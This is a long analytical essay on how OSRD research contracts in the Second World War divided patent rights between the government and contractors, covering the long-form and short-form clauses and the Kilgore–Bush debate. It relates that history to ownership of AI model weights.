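# Patent and Ownership Terms in OSRD Research Contracts as a Precedent for Wartime Rights in AI Models

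## What does an ownership clause in a research contract decide, and why did OSRD need one?

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was the United States agency that bought military and medical research during the Second World War. It had no laboratories of its own and contracted with companies, universities and hospitals. Because research tends to produce inventions, the two sides had to settle who would own them. Their terms are an example of how a government and private industry divided the rights to urgent, expensive and secret technology. Governments now face a similar division over artificial intelligence (AI) models, which private companies build and armed forces want to use.

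One early contract shows the problem. In the spring of 1940 D. B. Parkinson, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, was working on an instrument that plotted voltages on a strip of paper. Parkinson dreamed one night of a gun that brought down an aircraft with every shot and had the small electrical control for the instrument's pen mounted on its side. By June Parkinson had proposed an electrical gun director, a machine that tracks an aircraft and calculates where to aim so that the shell will hit it. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell 1996) recounts that Bell Labs paid for the early work itself until a government contract took effect on 6 November 1940. AT&T's manufacturing company, Western Electric, later made more than 1,500 of the directors.

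The director calculated with voltages, so it needed amplifiers that could add them. On 1 May 1941, six months into the contract, the Bell Labs engineer Karl Swartzel applied for a patent on a "summing amplifier". The patent was issued on 11 June 1946, after the war had ended, according to the copy on Google Patents (*Summing amplifier*). The *Op Amp Applications Handbook* describes Swartzel's design as the possible origin of the operational amplifier, which Mindell counts among the most common building blocks of modern electronics. The Army wanted such circuits for its guns, and Bell Labs, like others, had good reason to want them for peacetime products. George Philbrick, who had served in the government's wartime section on gun control, founded a company in 1946 that became important in developing these amplifiers.

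### Title, licences and their limits

A patent lets its owner stop everyone else from making, using or selling an invention for a fixed time, in return for publishing how the invention works. Patents then lasted seventeen years from the grant, so the one on the summing amplifier ran until June 1963. Title is ownership of the patent, including the power to exclude others and to sell or license it. A licence is permission to use something another party owns, within stated limits. The holder of an ordinary licence cannot decide who else may use the invention.

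If Bell Labs has title to the summing amplifier and the government has a royalty-free licence, which lets it use the invention without paying for each use, the Army can order gun directors from any factory. A newcomer such as Philbrick, however, has to buy a licence, design around the patent or wait until it expires in 1963. If the government has title instead, Bell Labs needs permission to use its own engineer's idea, and the government can give the same permission to Bell's competitors. In *The Control of Patent Rights Resulting from Federal Research* (1947), Kreeger treated government ownership as equivalent in practice to giving the invention to the public, whereas a company with title could sell the invention, use it or suppress it. Kreeger was not neutral, because he had edited the Attorney General's report of that year, which recommended government ownership.

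The value of a licence depends on its scope, duration and price. Its scope determines which acts it permits, for what purposes, and whether the holder can extend it to suppliers. A licence for defence purposes would cover a government's anti-aircraft guns but would not obviously cover a calculating machine at its weather bureau. The licence might last for the whole life of the patent, or only for the length of the contract or the war, and the owner may or may not be able to revoke it. Since 1910 a patent owner had been unable to block the government's own use of an invention and could only sue for compensation, so a free licence mainly saved the government from paying that compensation.

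Research contractors almost always required their staff to sign over patent rights, Kreeger noted, which left the company and the government as the possible owners. No general statute determined which of them owned an invention, and they were free to agree on any division. If a contract had no ownership clause, Kreeger thought, the courts would probably apply the rules for employers and employees. The government would own whatever came out of a contract that contemplated invention, and would get a free licence to anything else. Kreeger had only two lower-court decisions to go on. Even so, a company about to assign its best people to military research would hardly have welcomed the risk of losing its patents, and it had good reason to want the terms in writing.

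The parties also had to decide which inventions the clause covered. Background rights cover what a contractor had before the contract or developed independently of it, while contract-made rights cover what the contractor invents or develops while performing it. Bell Labs brought a great deal of background technology to the gun director. Parkinson's original proposal listed three things the laboratory already had: a machine for winding electrical controls to any shape, a circuit for measuring very slow rotation, and fast electric motors that corrected their own errors. The Bell Laboratories Record (1945), the house magazine, also traced the director to pre-war work on recording telephone signals.

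Bell Labs had held Harold Black's patent on the feedback amplifier since 1937, and the patent did not expire until the 1950s. In a feedback amplifier, part of the output returns to the input and steadies the whole circuit. Suominen notes in *Wave Translation System* that anyone who designs a circuit around an operational amplifier uses Black's principle. A government with full title to the summing amplifier might therefore still have needed Bell's permission to build one. Some wartime agencies anticipated this problem and took an option to buy "reproduction rights", the officials' term for a licence under the contractor's other patents that covered the same article.

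The two kinds of rights are easier to define than to tell apart. Swartzel was already contributing ideas to the gun director in July 1940, when Bell Labs was paying for everything, but he applied for the patent when the government was paying. Whether the amplifier was part of the company's background or was made under the contract could depend on a dated page in a laboratory notebook, and on whether the clause treats an invention as made when someone has the idea or when someone first makes it work.

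### The committee, the agency and the contracts

Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer and former vice president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was running the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research foundation, when France began to collapse. On 12 June 1940 he took President Franklin Roosevelt a plan for civilian scientists to work on weapons. On 27 June Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), with Bush as chairman. Critics called this an end run by a small group seeking money and authority outside the established channels, and Bush later agreed with that description.

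*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) lists the other members: the presidents of Harvard and MIT; the physicist Richard Tolman; one representative each from the Army and the Navy; Conway Coe, the Commissioner of Patents; and Frank Jewett, the founding president of Bell Labs. Bell Labs was the contractor in the gun-director case, so it had one of its own people on the committee that hired it. *The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) Collection*, a Library of Congress guide, gives "Patents and Inventions" as one of the committee's first five divisions, alongside armour, bombs, communications and detection, so ownership was on the agenda from the beginning.

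At its first meeting, on 2 July, the committee decided to contract out all of its research. Gross and Sampat call this a radical move for its time. Before the war, private industry had financed about two-thirds of American research, by Kreeger's figures, and except in agriculture, the federal government had paid for very little research outside its own facilities.

The decision also made an ownership clause necessary. If the committee had hired the scientists, it could have started from the law on employees' inventions, under which an employer owned what it had engaged someone to invent. But Parkinson and Swartzel worked for Bell Labs. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat 2020) includes ownership in a short list of questions that any crash research programme has to answer, along with what to work on, whom to hire and how to pay them.

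The contracts did not order an invention, so their description of the work did not settle who would own one. *Organizing scientific research for war* (Stewart, 1948), the agency's administrative history, describes a deliberately loose performance clause, which Gross and Sampat quote: the contractor agreed to investigate a problem and submit a final report by a certain date. Contractors also tended to start work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. For the gun director, Mindell cites a memorandum of agreement between the committee and Bell Labs dated 19 May 1941, more than six months after the contract took effect and eighteen days after the application for the summing-amplifier patent.

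NDRC could show that a device would work but had little means of developing it further, and it did not cover medicine. *Executive Order 8807* (Roosevelt, 1941) created OSRD on 28 June 1941, a year after NDRC's founding, to fill both gaps. Bush became OSRD's director, and NDRC and a Committee on Medical Research became two of its branches. The order gave Bush power to contract with universities, companies and individuals for "studies, experimental investigations, and reports". It kept a seat for the Commissioner of Patents but contained nothing on who would own the results, so the contracts had to settle ownership.

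The ownership clauses came to cover a large body of research. OSRD's spending rose from $6.2 million in its first year to $142.5 million in its third. By the middle of 1946, according to Gross and Sampat, it had spent over $536 million through more than 2,500 contracts, or over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. The Library of Congress guide gives a lower total of $450 million. The research yielded nearly 8,000 inventions and about 3,000 patents. When OSRD closed at the end of 1947, many of the patents had well over a decade left to run.

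### What there is to own in an AI model

An AI model is a very large quantity of arithmetic, and the summing amplifier happens to perform the basic step. It takes several input voltages, multiplies each by a fixed factor and adds the results. So long as the amplifier's own gain is very large, the output is

V_out = −(R_f/R₁ · V₁ + R_f/R₂ · V₂ + R_f/R₃ · V₃)

where V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the inputs, R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the resistors through which they enter, and R_f is the resistor that feeds the output back. A smaller resistor on an input makes that input count for more. Swartzel's example uses one megohm throughout, so every factor is one and the circuit simply adds, with the sign reversed.

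A neural network, the type of program behind today's leading AI models, also multiplies inputs by factors and adds them up, with a simple further operation between rounds. It does this billions of times, using factors set by training rather than by hand. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each factor slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text and other material. The final factors are the model weights. The weights fit in a set of computer files and, together with the code that runs them, make up the working model.

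Training methods are the procedures, code, data preparation and know-how that go into producing the weights. They are valuable on their own because a competitor who learns them can make a comparable model without seeing the original. A fine-tuned model is an existing model that has been trained further for a particular use, for instance on an air force's maintenance records. The old line between background rights and rights made under the contract is very awkward to apply to a fine-tuned model, because the company made the original model before the contract, the further training happens under the contract, and the result is usually one set of numbers that mixes the two. Some techniques store the changes in a small separate file, but that file doesn't work without the original model.

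Some developers publish their models' weights, but the companies with the most capable models, known as frontier models, mostly hold theirs as trade secrets. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unlike patent law, trade secret law gives no protection against a rival who arrives at the same thing independently.

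Companies had secrets in 1940 too, and Stewart wrote of the know-how they had built up over years at their own expense. But the wartime clauses allocated patents, and a patent, unlike a file of weights, is a published description of an invention. Anyone who read Swartzel's patent in June 1946 could find the resistor values and the types of vacuum tube and start building the circuit. The only barrier was legal, and it lasted until the patent expired in 1963.

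Secret weights come with no publication to read and no date when the secrecy must end, though newer models may make them worthless long before a patent would have expired. Permission to use the weights is worth little without delivery, which means handing over an actual copy, or at least access to a machine that runs one. Once someone has a copy, the limits of the licence are hard to enforce. The holder can duplicate the file, train the model further or run it for purposes the owner never agreed to, and if the weights leak to the public, their secrecy can't be restored.

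OSRD eventually used two patent clauses. One gave the company first claim to title, and the other let the government decide who got it. Senator Harley Kilgore wanted the government to own what it paid for. Which of these terms, if any, would carry over to an AI developer whose most valuable property is a file it has never shared?

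## Who owned the inventions made under OSRD contracts?

Under its first contracts, NDRC alone decided whether to apply for a patent on an invention and who would own any patent that resulted, on the principle that the public should own what it had paid for. Several companies refused to sign. After long negotiations, as Gross and Sampat recount, NDRC wrote a second clause that gave the contractor first claim to the patent. The new clause became known as the long form because it ran to several paragraphs, and the original became known as the short form. OSRD used both for the rest of the war.

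About two-thirds of OSRD's contracts, including almost all of those with companies, left the patents with the contractors. But by Kreeger's figures, contracts that reserved the patent rights to the government accounted for about two-thirds of OSRD's spending, because the largest laboratories worked under the short form. The common summary that Bush left the patents with the contractors is therefore wrong for most of the money.

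### Why companies refused the first clause

Irvin Stewart, OSRD's former executive secretary, wrote in a passage quoted by Gross and Sampat that companies objected to the original clause because NDRC wanted them to move their best people from their own problems to the government's, at cost. According to Kreeger, OSRD repaid an industrial contractor's actual expenses and added an overhead allowance equal to its spending on direct labour. For a university, the allowance was half that. Neither account mentions a separate fee for profit, so a patent with peacetime uses was probably the main commercial gain a company could expect.

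The companies also thought the government was asking for more than its money had bought. NDRC chose them for know-how they had developed at their own expense, and much of the research was close to their regular work, so they might have made some of the inventions later anyway. Some contracts called only for a minor adaptation of something the company had already invented. Stewart wrote that in those cases the government's contribution to the final product was "relatively insignificant". Yet the government could take title to the adapted product, license the company's competitors and refuse a licence to the company itself.

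The wording of the clause justified that last fear, because it made a government official's judgment final and reserved no licence for the contractor.

Stewart had helped to administer the policy he was explaining, so his account is not neutral. Bush took the same view in a letter that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (1945) sent to the Justice Department, which was then preparing to recommend government ownership. Bush wrote that the agency could not have achieved what it did if government ownership had been the rule in 1940. He was endorsing a longer letter from Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, who argued that government ownership would also raise the price of contracts. In Patterson's experience, contractors that gave the government a free licence wanted their costs and a profit, while those that had to give up title also wanted payment for their accumulated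 knowledge and for the loss of exclusive commercial rights.

Kreeger replied that OSRD had paid by the same formula whether or not it took title. This is limited evidence, because the companies that cared most about title had refused the short form and so never quoted a price for it. Kreeger had better evidence from the Army's Quartermaster Corps, which tried for about six months to get title in its development contracts and succeeded in about half of them. Kreeger took this as a sign that industry would have accepted government ownership if the whole government had insisted. But the Corps failed to get title in the other half, and its policy was to give way when a contractor offered "cogent objections". I don't think the evidence justifies either side's certainty, but some companies plainly did refuse in 1940, and NDRC had no time to find out how long they would hold out.

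### What the long form said

Manhattan District (1946), the patent volume of the Army's history of the atomic bomb project, reprints both clauses. The long form first covered patents the contractor already had and then, more importantly, inventions made under the contract.

Before the final settlement, the contractor had to disclose every invention made in the work and state in writing which ones it had filed or would file patent applications for. If the government wanted to patent any of the others, it notified the contractor, which could then file after all or let the government file. The contractor kept title to the inventions for which it filed.

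If the contractor declined to file, the government could do so at its own expense. The contractor then had to get the inventor's signature on the papers and assign title to the government, but it could keep a non-exclusive licence. That licence could pass only to someone who bought the whole business to which it belonged.

In return for first claim to title, the contractor gave the government a non-exclusive, irrevocable, royalty-free licence to every invention made under the contract, patented or not. The contractor could not withdraw the licence when the war ended. The government could make or use the invention, or "have made" what it needed, which meant it could order from the contractor's competitors. It could also sell equipment containing the invention, so the licence covered later sales of army surplus.

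The licence covered only "military, naval, and national defense purposes". NDRC had tried and failed to get a licence for all government uses, according to Gross and Sampat. A civilian agency therefore had no clear right to free use of an invention that the government had paid to develop, and the owner could claim compensation under the law of 1910.

The long form gave the government only an option to buy a licence to patents that the contractor already held on the subject of the contract. The licence was again for defence purposes, and the two sides would negotiate a reasonable royalty when the government asked for it. The government got no licence to an invention that the contractor first developed independently, at its own expense, after the contract began, because such an invention fell outside both parts of the clause.

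The boundary between the two parts depended on the patent-law term "reduced to practice". An inventor can reduce an invention to practice by building it and showing that it works (actual reduction) or by filing a patent application (constructive reduction). The free licence covered inventions first reduced to practice as a result of the contract. An idea that an engineer had sketched before the contract but built during it would normally count as contract-made.

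Whether the Army had to pay for Swartzel's summing amplifier could depend on which date the contract was counted from. Suppose the gun-director contract carried the long form, as almost all industrial contracts did, and nobody had built the amplifier before the contract took effect on 6 November 1940. The patent application of 1 May 1941 then came during the contract, and the Army got a free licence. But the paid option covered inventions developed "heretofore", and NDRC and Bell Labs did not sign their memorandum of agreement until 19 May 1941. Counted from the signing, the amplifier was a background invention, which the clause expressly excluded from the free licence. The effective date was presumably the one that counted.

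### The short form and the large laboratories

The short form, a single paragraph, required the contractor to give the government's contracting officer complete information on any patentable invention. The officer had "sole power" to decide whether anyone would file for a patent and who would get title and other rights. The contractor also had to put these terms into its employment contracts with everyone who worked on the project.

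This clause gave an official the power to choose who owned an invention, rather than automatically giving the government title. According to the Manhattan District's history, officials expected that in atomic research the government would normally take all the rights, but the officer would decide invention by invention and could leave rights with a contractor whose earlier know-how had led to the result. The short form also contained no option on background patents, so an older patent could still limit the use of a new circuit after an official took title to it.

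According to Gross and Sampat, OSRD used this clause where it had supplied much of the equipment, staff and training. It became standard for radar at MIT, rocketry at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and submarine detection at Columbia. The companies' argument about prior investment was much weaker at these places. NDRC created MIT's Radiation Laboratory, for example, only in November 1940. The laboratory's work started from the cavity magnetron, a British device for generating powerful short radio waves, and its staff grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000, drawn from universities and companies around the country. MIT housed the laboratory and provided some experienced people, but it could hardly claim that the government was taking the product of a business MIT had long been running.

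The Radiation Laboratory drew staff from many places, so some of its inventions were difficult to assign to one employer. Companies sent engineers there to learn how to manufacture its radar sets, and other contractors and the armed services were working on radar at the same time. OSRD set up a radar patent programme through which these groups exchanged inventions and coordinated their patent applications. The atomic project later adopted an explicit rule that inventions by borrowed staff fell under the patent clause of the organisation where they were working.

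OSRD's own technical staff also had to assign their inventions to the government. Kreeger quotes Bush as explaining that contractors would trust these officials only if they weren't seeking patents for themselves. An official who visited several competing laboratories would otherwise have been well placed to patent an improvement on what they had shown him.

### Medicine and its exceptions

Medical contracts also used the short form. This caused little argument at first, because medicine had strong norms against patenting, especially when the public had paid for the research. Those norms suited universities and hospitals better than drug companies, and the Committee on Medical Research sometimes changed its terms to recruit a company it needed.

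Growing penicillin from mould was mainly a production problem. The substance was already known, so a company could hope to patent little beyond its manufacturing process. The companies paid for that work themselves. Making penicillin synthetically was a research problem, and several leading companies had begun work on it before the committee approached them. The committee gave them token contracts, which carried no money and served mainly to arrange patent licences and the exchange of information. These companies had an unusually good case against government title, since the government wasn't paying for their research. The whole synthetic programme included nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. It did not produce a practical synthesis during the war, so there were no profits from one to divide.

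In malaria research, many companies avoided the problem by not signing formal contracts. Gross and Sampat, drawing on a history of the programme, suggest the short form may have deterred them. The government still wanted their chemicals because the Japanese capture of Java had cut off most of the American supply of quinine, the standard treatment. So the committee created categories of confidential information that let a company submit a compound for testing without giving up its commercial interest in it.

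William Mansfield Clark, who led the programme, was very protective of the companies, while Bush and A. N. Richards, the medical committee's chairman, wanted wider disclosure. By the end, the programme had supported the testing of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and about 80 in people, and its published survey included material from over 100 companies and institutions. The companies had found a third way to deal with the government, which was to share material in confidence without changing who owned it.

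### The atomic contracts change clauses

NDRC's first atomic contracts used the long form. In 1940 nobody knew whether a bomb was possible, and the committee's leaders disagreed about whether the research had military value. In the late spring or summer of 1942, when the project had become far more serious, Roosevelt told Bush to secure government title to its patents as far as possible. OSRD then renegotiated the contracts to the short form and made the change retroactive to the start of each contract. According to Kreeger, virtually all the contractors agreed, even where they had already applied for patents.

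The purpose differed from that of NDRC's original clause. According to the Manhattan District's history, the President wanted as much control over the atomic project as patents could provide. Title let the government keep manufacturers from using atomic inventions, whereas at the Radiation Laboratory it could open radar inventions to every manufacturer. The Commissioner of Patents put nearly all the atomic applications under secrecy orders, so the public could not learn from them how the inventions worked, as it normally would.

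Kreeger used the episode as evidence that companies would accept government ownership when the government insisted on it. It does show that they could give up rights they had already won. But these were wartime contracts for a secret weapon with few potential customers other than the government, so contractors had practical reasons to cooperate. When the Army later renegotiated patent clauses, it usually waited until a contract came up for extension and made the retroactive change one of the conditions. A company asked in 1940 to surrender a patent on a radio component probably had less reason to agree.

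The Army took over most of the atomic contracts in 1943, and it soon found that the short form was too blunt for some of the companies it needed. A manufacturer might adapt one of its ordinary products for the project and make an improvement with uses that had nothing to do with atomic energy. The Army's answer was to divide the rights by field. In March 1944 Captain Robert Lavender, the project's patent adviser, sent out three standard clauses:

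| Type of work | What the contractor was sure to keep |
|---|---|
| Basic atomic research | Nothing, unless the contracting officer decided otherwise |
| Work only indirectly related to basic atomic research, in a field where the contractor had an established business | A non-exclusive licence for uses outside the project |
| Routine work, or small changes to the contractor's ordinary products | The sole licence for uses outside the project, with the right to license others |

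The government had title in all three cases, but the third clause met the companies' main complaint of 1940, the fear that they would lose their own line of business. Suppose a company altered one of its standard pumps for a uranium plant and invented a better seal. Under the third clause, it could sell the seal to oil refineries and stop a competitor from doing the same, while the government controlled every use in atomic energy.

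Even so, companies bargained for different terms. General Electric asked to keep title to inventions that were not important to the project, and got a clause allowing this in some contracts. Du Pont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, insisted on having no patent rights there and no duty to report inventions.

To enforce these clauses, the Army normally withheld the final payment until a representative of the contractor certified that all the laboratory notebooks had been examined and contained no unreported inventions. By the end of 1946, examiners had gone through 6,305 notebooks. Congress wrote government control of atomic inventions into law that year in the Atomic Energy Act.

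### How much fell under each clause

Kreeger gives the clearest figures on how contracts were divided between the two clauses. About one-third of OSRD's contracts, worth over $325 million, gave the government what Kreeger calls a full assignment of patent rights, which must mean the short form. Most of these were with academic institutions. The rest left title with the contractor, and they included nearly all the industrial contracts and about half of the academic ones. Universities therefore often got the long form too, and one with a small, ordinary research contract was about as likely to keep title as not.

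The short form covered a third of the contracts but two-thirds of the money, so the average short-form contract was about four times as large as the average long-form one. The budgets of OSRD's divisions are roughly consistent with this split. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) lists the contract authorisations, most of them from 1943 onwards: $104.5 million for radar, $85.2 million for rockets, $33.9 million for underwater warfare, $24.7 million for medicine and $18.1 million for atomic fission. Together these come to about 63 per cent of the total, which is close to Kreeger's two-thirds. The comparison is rough because some of that money went to companies under the long form.

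OSRD, which Bush ran, made far more use of government ownership than the War Department or the Navy. Together the three agencies spent nearly all the government's wartime research money. Kreeger found that the War Department took title to inventions in only 37 research contracts between 1940 and 1945, and that the Navy apparently did so in none of about 2,350.

A matching breakdown of the patents is harder to find. The share of spending under each clause does not show how many of OSRD's roughly 3,000 patents the government owned, because a large laboratory might produce few patentable inventions for its size, and ownership under either clause could differ from the usual outcome. The Patent Office's register of government interests should help. *The Government Patent Register* (Gross and Sampat, 2024) provides data from it that show whether the government had title to each patent or only a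 licence.

The same register helps to explain why published counts of patents differ. Many patents under which the government had only a licence do not mention government funding, so a search of the patent texts will miss them. Counts also depend on their date, because applications could take years to become patents, especially when they were secret. The President had also put all the government's atomic patent rights in the custody of OSRD's director, including those from the Army's own contracts, so a count of patents held in the director's name can include inventions that OSRD did not pay for.

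The number of contracts also depends on what is counted. Gross and Sampat give a total of more than 2,500, but the groups they list (about 1,500 from NDRC, 570 from the medical committee and 100 for atomic fission) add up to about 2,170. Contracts often ran for about six months before an extension, and the Army took over some partway through. Counting extensions or transferred contracts separately could easily change the total by a few hundred.

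### One circuit under both clauses

Suppose two engineers invent the same circuit for adding voltages in 1942, one working for a company under the long form and the other for a university laboratory under the short form. The two cases are treated separately here, with each engineer as the only inventor.

The company reports the circuit, files an application and receives a patent in 1946. During the war the Army orders gun directors containing the circuit from three manufacturers, and none of them owes the company anything for it. After the war, a small instrument maker would infringe the patent if it sold the circuit to laboratories without the company's permission, but it needs no permission to fill an Army order for the same circuit for a new gun.

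If the company had declined to file because it saw no commercial future in the circuit, the government could have applied for the patent instead. The company could still have made and sold the circuit under its retained licence, but it could not have stopped the instrument maker, who would have needed permission only from the government.

At the university, the engineer reports the circuit and the contracting officer decides who will own it, most likely having the government file for a patent and take title. After the war, the government can license the circuit to the instrument maker, the company and anyone else who asks, probably without charge. The university also needs a licence, and so does the engineer who leaves to start a business. None of them can stop the others from using the circuit. Kreeger notes that federal departments could ordinarily grant only non-exclusive, revocable licences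 unless Congress had authorised something stronger. A manufacturer that wanted a protected market before building a factory would have preferred to deal with the company.

The officer might instead decide that the circuit came from the university's own earlier work and let the university keep title. The university could then sell an exclusive licence, and the instrument maker would be no better off than in the first case.

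Even with a free licence from the government, the instrument maker might still need Bell Labs' permission to use Black's feedback principle before it could start selling.

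## What did Senator Kilgore want instead, and how did Bush answer him?

Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, thought the instrument maker should be free to use any circuit that taxpayers had paid for. He introduced a series of bills on government research between 1942 and 1946. Bush and the armed services objected even to the later ones, which claimed less from contractors. By the end, both sides accepted that the government should own some inventions and hold only a licence to others. They mostly disagreed about which should be the rule and who should have to justify an exception.

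### From compulsory licences to government ownership

Kilgore's first bill, the Technology Mobilization Act (S. 2721) of 1942, was mainly about war production. According to *Whose Drugs Are These?* in Issues in Science and Technology, Kilgore believed that large firms were getting most of the contracts with little reason to solve the most urgent problems quickly, while the government neglected small businesses and independent inventors. The bill would have set up an office to draft technical workers, share technical information and pay for research and production. The office could also have forced the owner of a patent that was holding up the war effort to license it to other firms for reasonable compensation, whether or not the government had paid for the invention. Under such compulsory licensing, the owner keeps title but cannot refuse a licence.

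At the hearings late that year, Kilgore told a witness he had heard that people were privately patenting ideas from laboratories the government was financing, but said he didn't know if it was true. It was true, and it was the normal arrangement under OSRD's industrial contracts.

The second bill, S. 702 of 1943, replaced general compulsory licensing with federal control of inventions that the government had helped to pay for. It would have created an Office of Scientific and Technical Mobilization, the subject of the April hearings in U.S. Congress' *Scientific and technical mobilization* (1943). Section 7 would have given this office the exclusive right to use or license "any invention, discovery, patent, or patent right" that resulted from research done with federal "money, credit, physical facilities, or personnel".

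The section applied retroactively to Roosevelt's declaration of national emergency on 27 May 1941, so it covered inventions that the government had already agreed to let companies keep. Bell Labs had applied for the patent on the summing amplifier 26 days before the declaration, and might have had to argue about whether the invention dated from the application or from later work on the gun director. The mention of physical facilities was also so broad that, read literally, it could have taken an invention from a company that had developed it almost entirely with its own money and then tested it for a week at an army range.

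S. 702 would also have compelled companies to disclose information developed in their laboratories, including know-how, which the office would have made available to everyone on equal terms. For some competitors the know-how would have been worth more than a patent licence, because a patent describes an invention but often leaves out the techniques needed to manufacture it cheaply.

By 1944 Kilgore was planning for peacetime. He drafted a bill for a National Science Foundation that would finance both basic and applied research, and in July 1945 he introduced his subcommittee's version as S. 1297. The foundation would normally keep the rights to the discoveries it paid for, but the plan now made an exception for inventions in which a company had already invested heavily. According to Kreeger, the contractor would keep the patent in these cases, subject to a government licence and safeguards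 against suppressing the invention or using it unreasonably. This was a concession to Bush, who had raised the problem of background rights in his reply to S. 702.

### Kilgore's case for public ownership

Kilgore argued that the public had already paid for the research and should not have to pay again through royalties to the company that held the patent. At one hearing, he called this "a crying shame." Vice President Henry Wallace testified that every business should have full access to what the government had financed. Thurman Arnold, who had led the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the government needed to pay for research because private researchers would not spread the results widely. On that view, it made little sense for the government to buy the research and then leave a private company in control of the results.

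But the public had not always paid for everything. A. N. Richards, the head of OSRD's medical committee, recalled in the Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *Hearings on Science Legislation* (1945) that one company had supplied more than $80,000 worth of penicillin for free before the government began buying it in February 1943. Bush told the House Committee on Military Affairs, in hearings published as *Research and Development* (1945), that universities and companies did OSRD's research at cost and without profit. "At cost" was fairly generous, since it included the large overhead allowance. Kreeger noted that private sponsors who paid an outside laboratory for research usually took title or an exclusive licence. Kilgore was therefore asking for something close to ordinary commercial terms, at least where the government had paid for all of the work.

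Kilgore had strong evidence that the contracts went to a few large firms. By Kreeger's figures, the government paid almost 2,000 companies about $1 billion for research and development between 1940 and 1944. The largest 68 companies received two-thirds of the money, and the top ten received more than a third. The 68 averaged nearly $10 million each, and the others about $170,000. Kilgore's subcommittee found that more than 90 per cent of the government's research contracts with industrial laboratories let the contractor keep the patents.

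OSRD was a fairly small part of this problem. Industrial laboratories received about a third of its half-billion dollars, so OSRD can't have supplied much more than a sixth of the $1 billion. Kilgore's complaint fits Bush's agency much less well than it fits the War Department and the Navy, which spent most of the rest and almost never took title.

The last part of the argument was that private title turned public money into market power. At Senate hearings on atomic energy, Senators Eugene Millikin and Brien McMahon gave the example of two competing companies. The government asks one to make tanks and pays the other to do research in their industry. After the war, the second company owns valuable patents that its competitor's taxes helped pay for, while the first has learned to make a product with no peacetime market.

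The Smaller War Plants Corporation, a federal agency that helped small manufacturers get war work, predicted that this would happen across industry. It expected large contractors to control the peacetime uses of wartime research because they held the patents and their staff knew the research firsthand. Government ownership of the patents would not have removed the advantage of firsthand knowledge. In 1945 Kilgore could show who had received the money and the rights, but he could not yet show how much harm would follow, because many of the patents had not been issued and the markets for wartime inventions had barely opened.

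### Would the best firms stay away?

Bush replied to S. 702 at length in *A letter on the Kilgore bill from Vannevar Bush* (1944), which also covered a companion House bill. His immediate concern was the war. He argued that taking over patents retroactively would be irresponsible and would cause "a storm of controversy" while OSRD needed the companies' cooperation. He asked Congress to put off any radical change until the war was won. He also shared the companies' concern about inventions that merely adapted their earlier work.

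The fear that good firms would stay away had some basis, since several had refused NDRC's first clause in 1940. Kreeger's best counterexample was the Rubber Reserve Company, a government corporation that financed research on synthetic rubber. Its contracts let it open the resulting inventions to the whole industry, and it still found the contractors it wanted. Related government corporations that asked only for an ordinary licence paid their contractors on the same basis.

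The Rubber Reserve Company usually got this power through a free licence that it could sublicense to other companies, so it did not normally need title. Its contractors could hold the patents but could not use them to shut out competitors. This arrangement would have met much of Kilgore's concern about market power, which makes the debate's heavy focus on title a little surprising. The example is limited as evidence about other industries, because the government also owned synthetic-rubber plants that private companies ran, which gave those companies another reason to cooperate.

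Kreeger thought if the leading company refused a contract, the government should usually hire the second best. The leader had already invested in the problem and would probably keep working on it, so the public would get two research efforts. Philip White of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research went further and told Kilgore's subcommittee that it would be "all to the good" if large companies stayed away, because they did not need the money. These ideas are reasonable in peacetime, but in 1940 they could have meant taking work on the gun director away from Bell Labs during an emergency. Kreeger accepted that an emergency might justify leaving title with the contractor.

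### Did inventions need an exclusive owner?

Bush's other main argument was that patents encouraged "the first hazardous investment" needed to turn an invention into something useful, as he wrote in a letter to the National Patent Planning Commission, a body set up by Roosevelt. Suppose the summing amplifier needs $100,000 of further work before anyone can sell it as a laboratory instrument. If every manufacturer has a free licence, the company that spends the $100,000 may soon face competitors that copy the finished product without sharing the cost. Each manufacturer may therefore wait for another to go first.

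The best evidence at the time came from the Alien Property Custodian, the office that had seized enemy-owned patents. Between 1942 and 1945 the Custodian offered free, non-exclusive licences to about 22,000 inventions. Almost 1,000 licensees took out about 1,800 licences, which covered roughly half of the inventions. The Custodian also offered exclusive licences for limited periods to anyone who could show that exclusivity was necessary. Seven companies made preliminary requests, but none completed an application, and some settled for non-exclusive licences.

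These figures are evidence against the claim that companies generally needed exclusive rights, but they are weaker evidence about the inventions that worried Bush most. A company commits itself to very little by taking a free licence, so taking one does not prove that it went on to build anything. Many of the enemy inventions may also have already been in commercial use abroad, in which case someone else had made the risky first investment.

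For the difficult cases, Kreeger proposed that the government take title to everything and then, with approval from Congress, grant exclusive licences only for the inventions that needed them. Kreeger also proposed that the government remove much of the risk by paying for the pilot plant, the small trial factory that shows whether a process works. Bush told the House committee that OSRD had set up initial pilot plants during the war. This is probably one reason the lack of private patents in medicine caused OSRD so little trouble.

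Exclusive government licences would have created their own problem, because an official would have had to choose who got them. The Custodian and a War Department officer both warned that the richest companies would tend to win if the licences were auctioned. That would have brought back the concentration Kilgore was trying to prevent. Industry's own witnesses preferred opening government-owned patents to everyone, partly because they did not want officials supervising licensees. But they were talking about patents the government already owned, and were not agreeing to hand over more.

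### The objection to a single rule

Bush accepted government ownership in some cases and had often used the short form himself. When the Justice Department proposed government ownership in all cases in 1945, he was inclined to accept it for government employees. He objected to treating industrial contractors the same way, because they brought their own know-how and a substantial investment.

Flexibility made good sense, since OSRD had worked with two clauses and had changed them when it needed to. But it left the decision to officials, some of whom came from organisations that received the contracts. Bush admitted in his letter to Kilgore that the government had "no fully adequate method" of handling the patents for the public's benefit.

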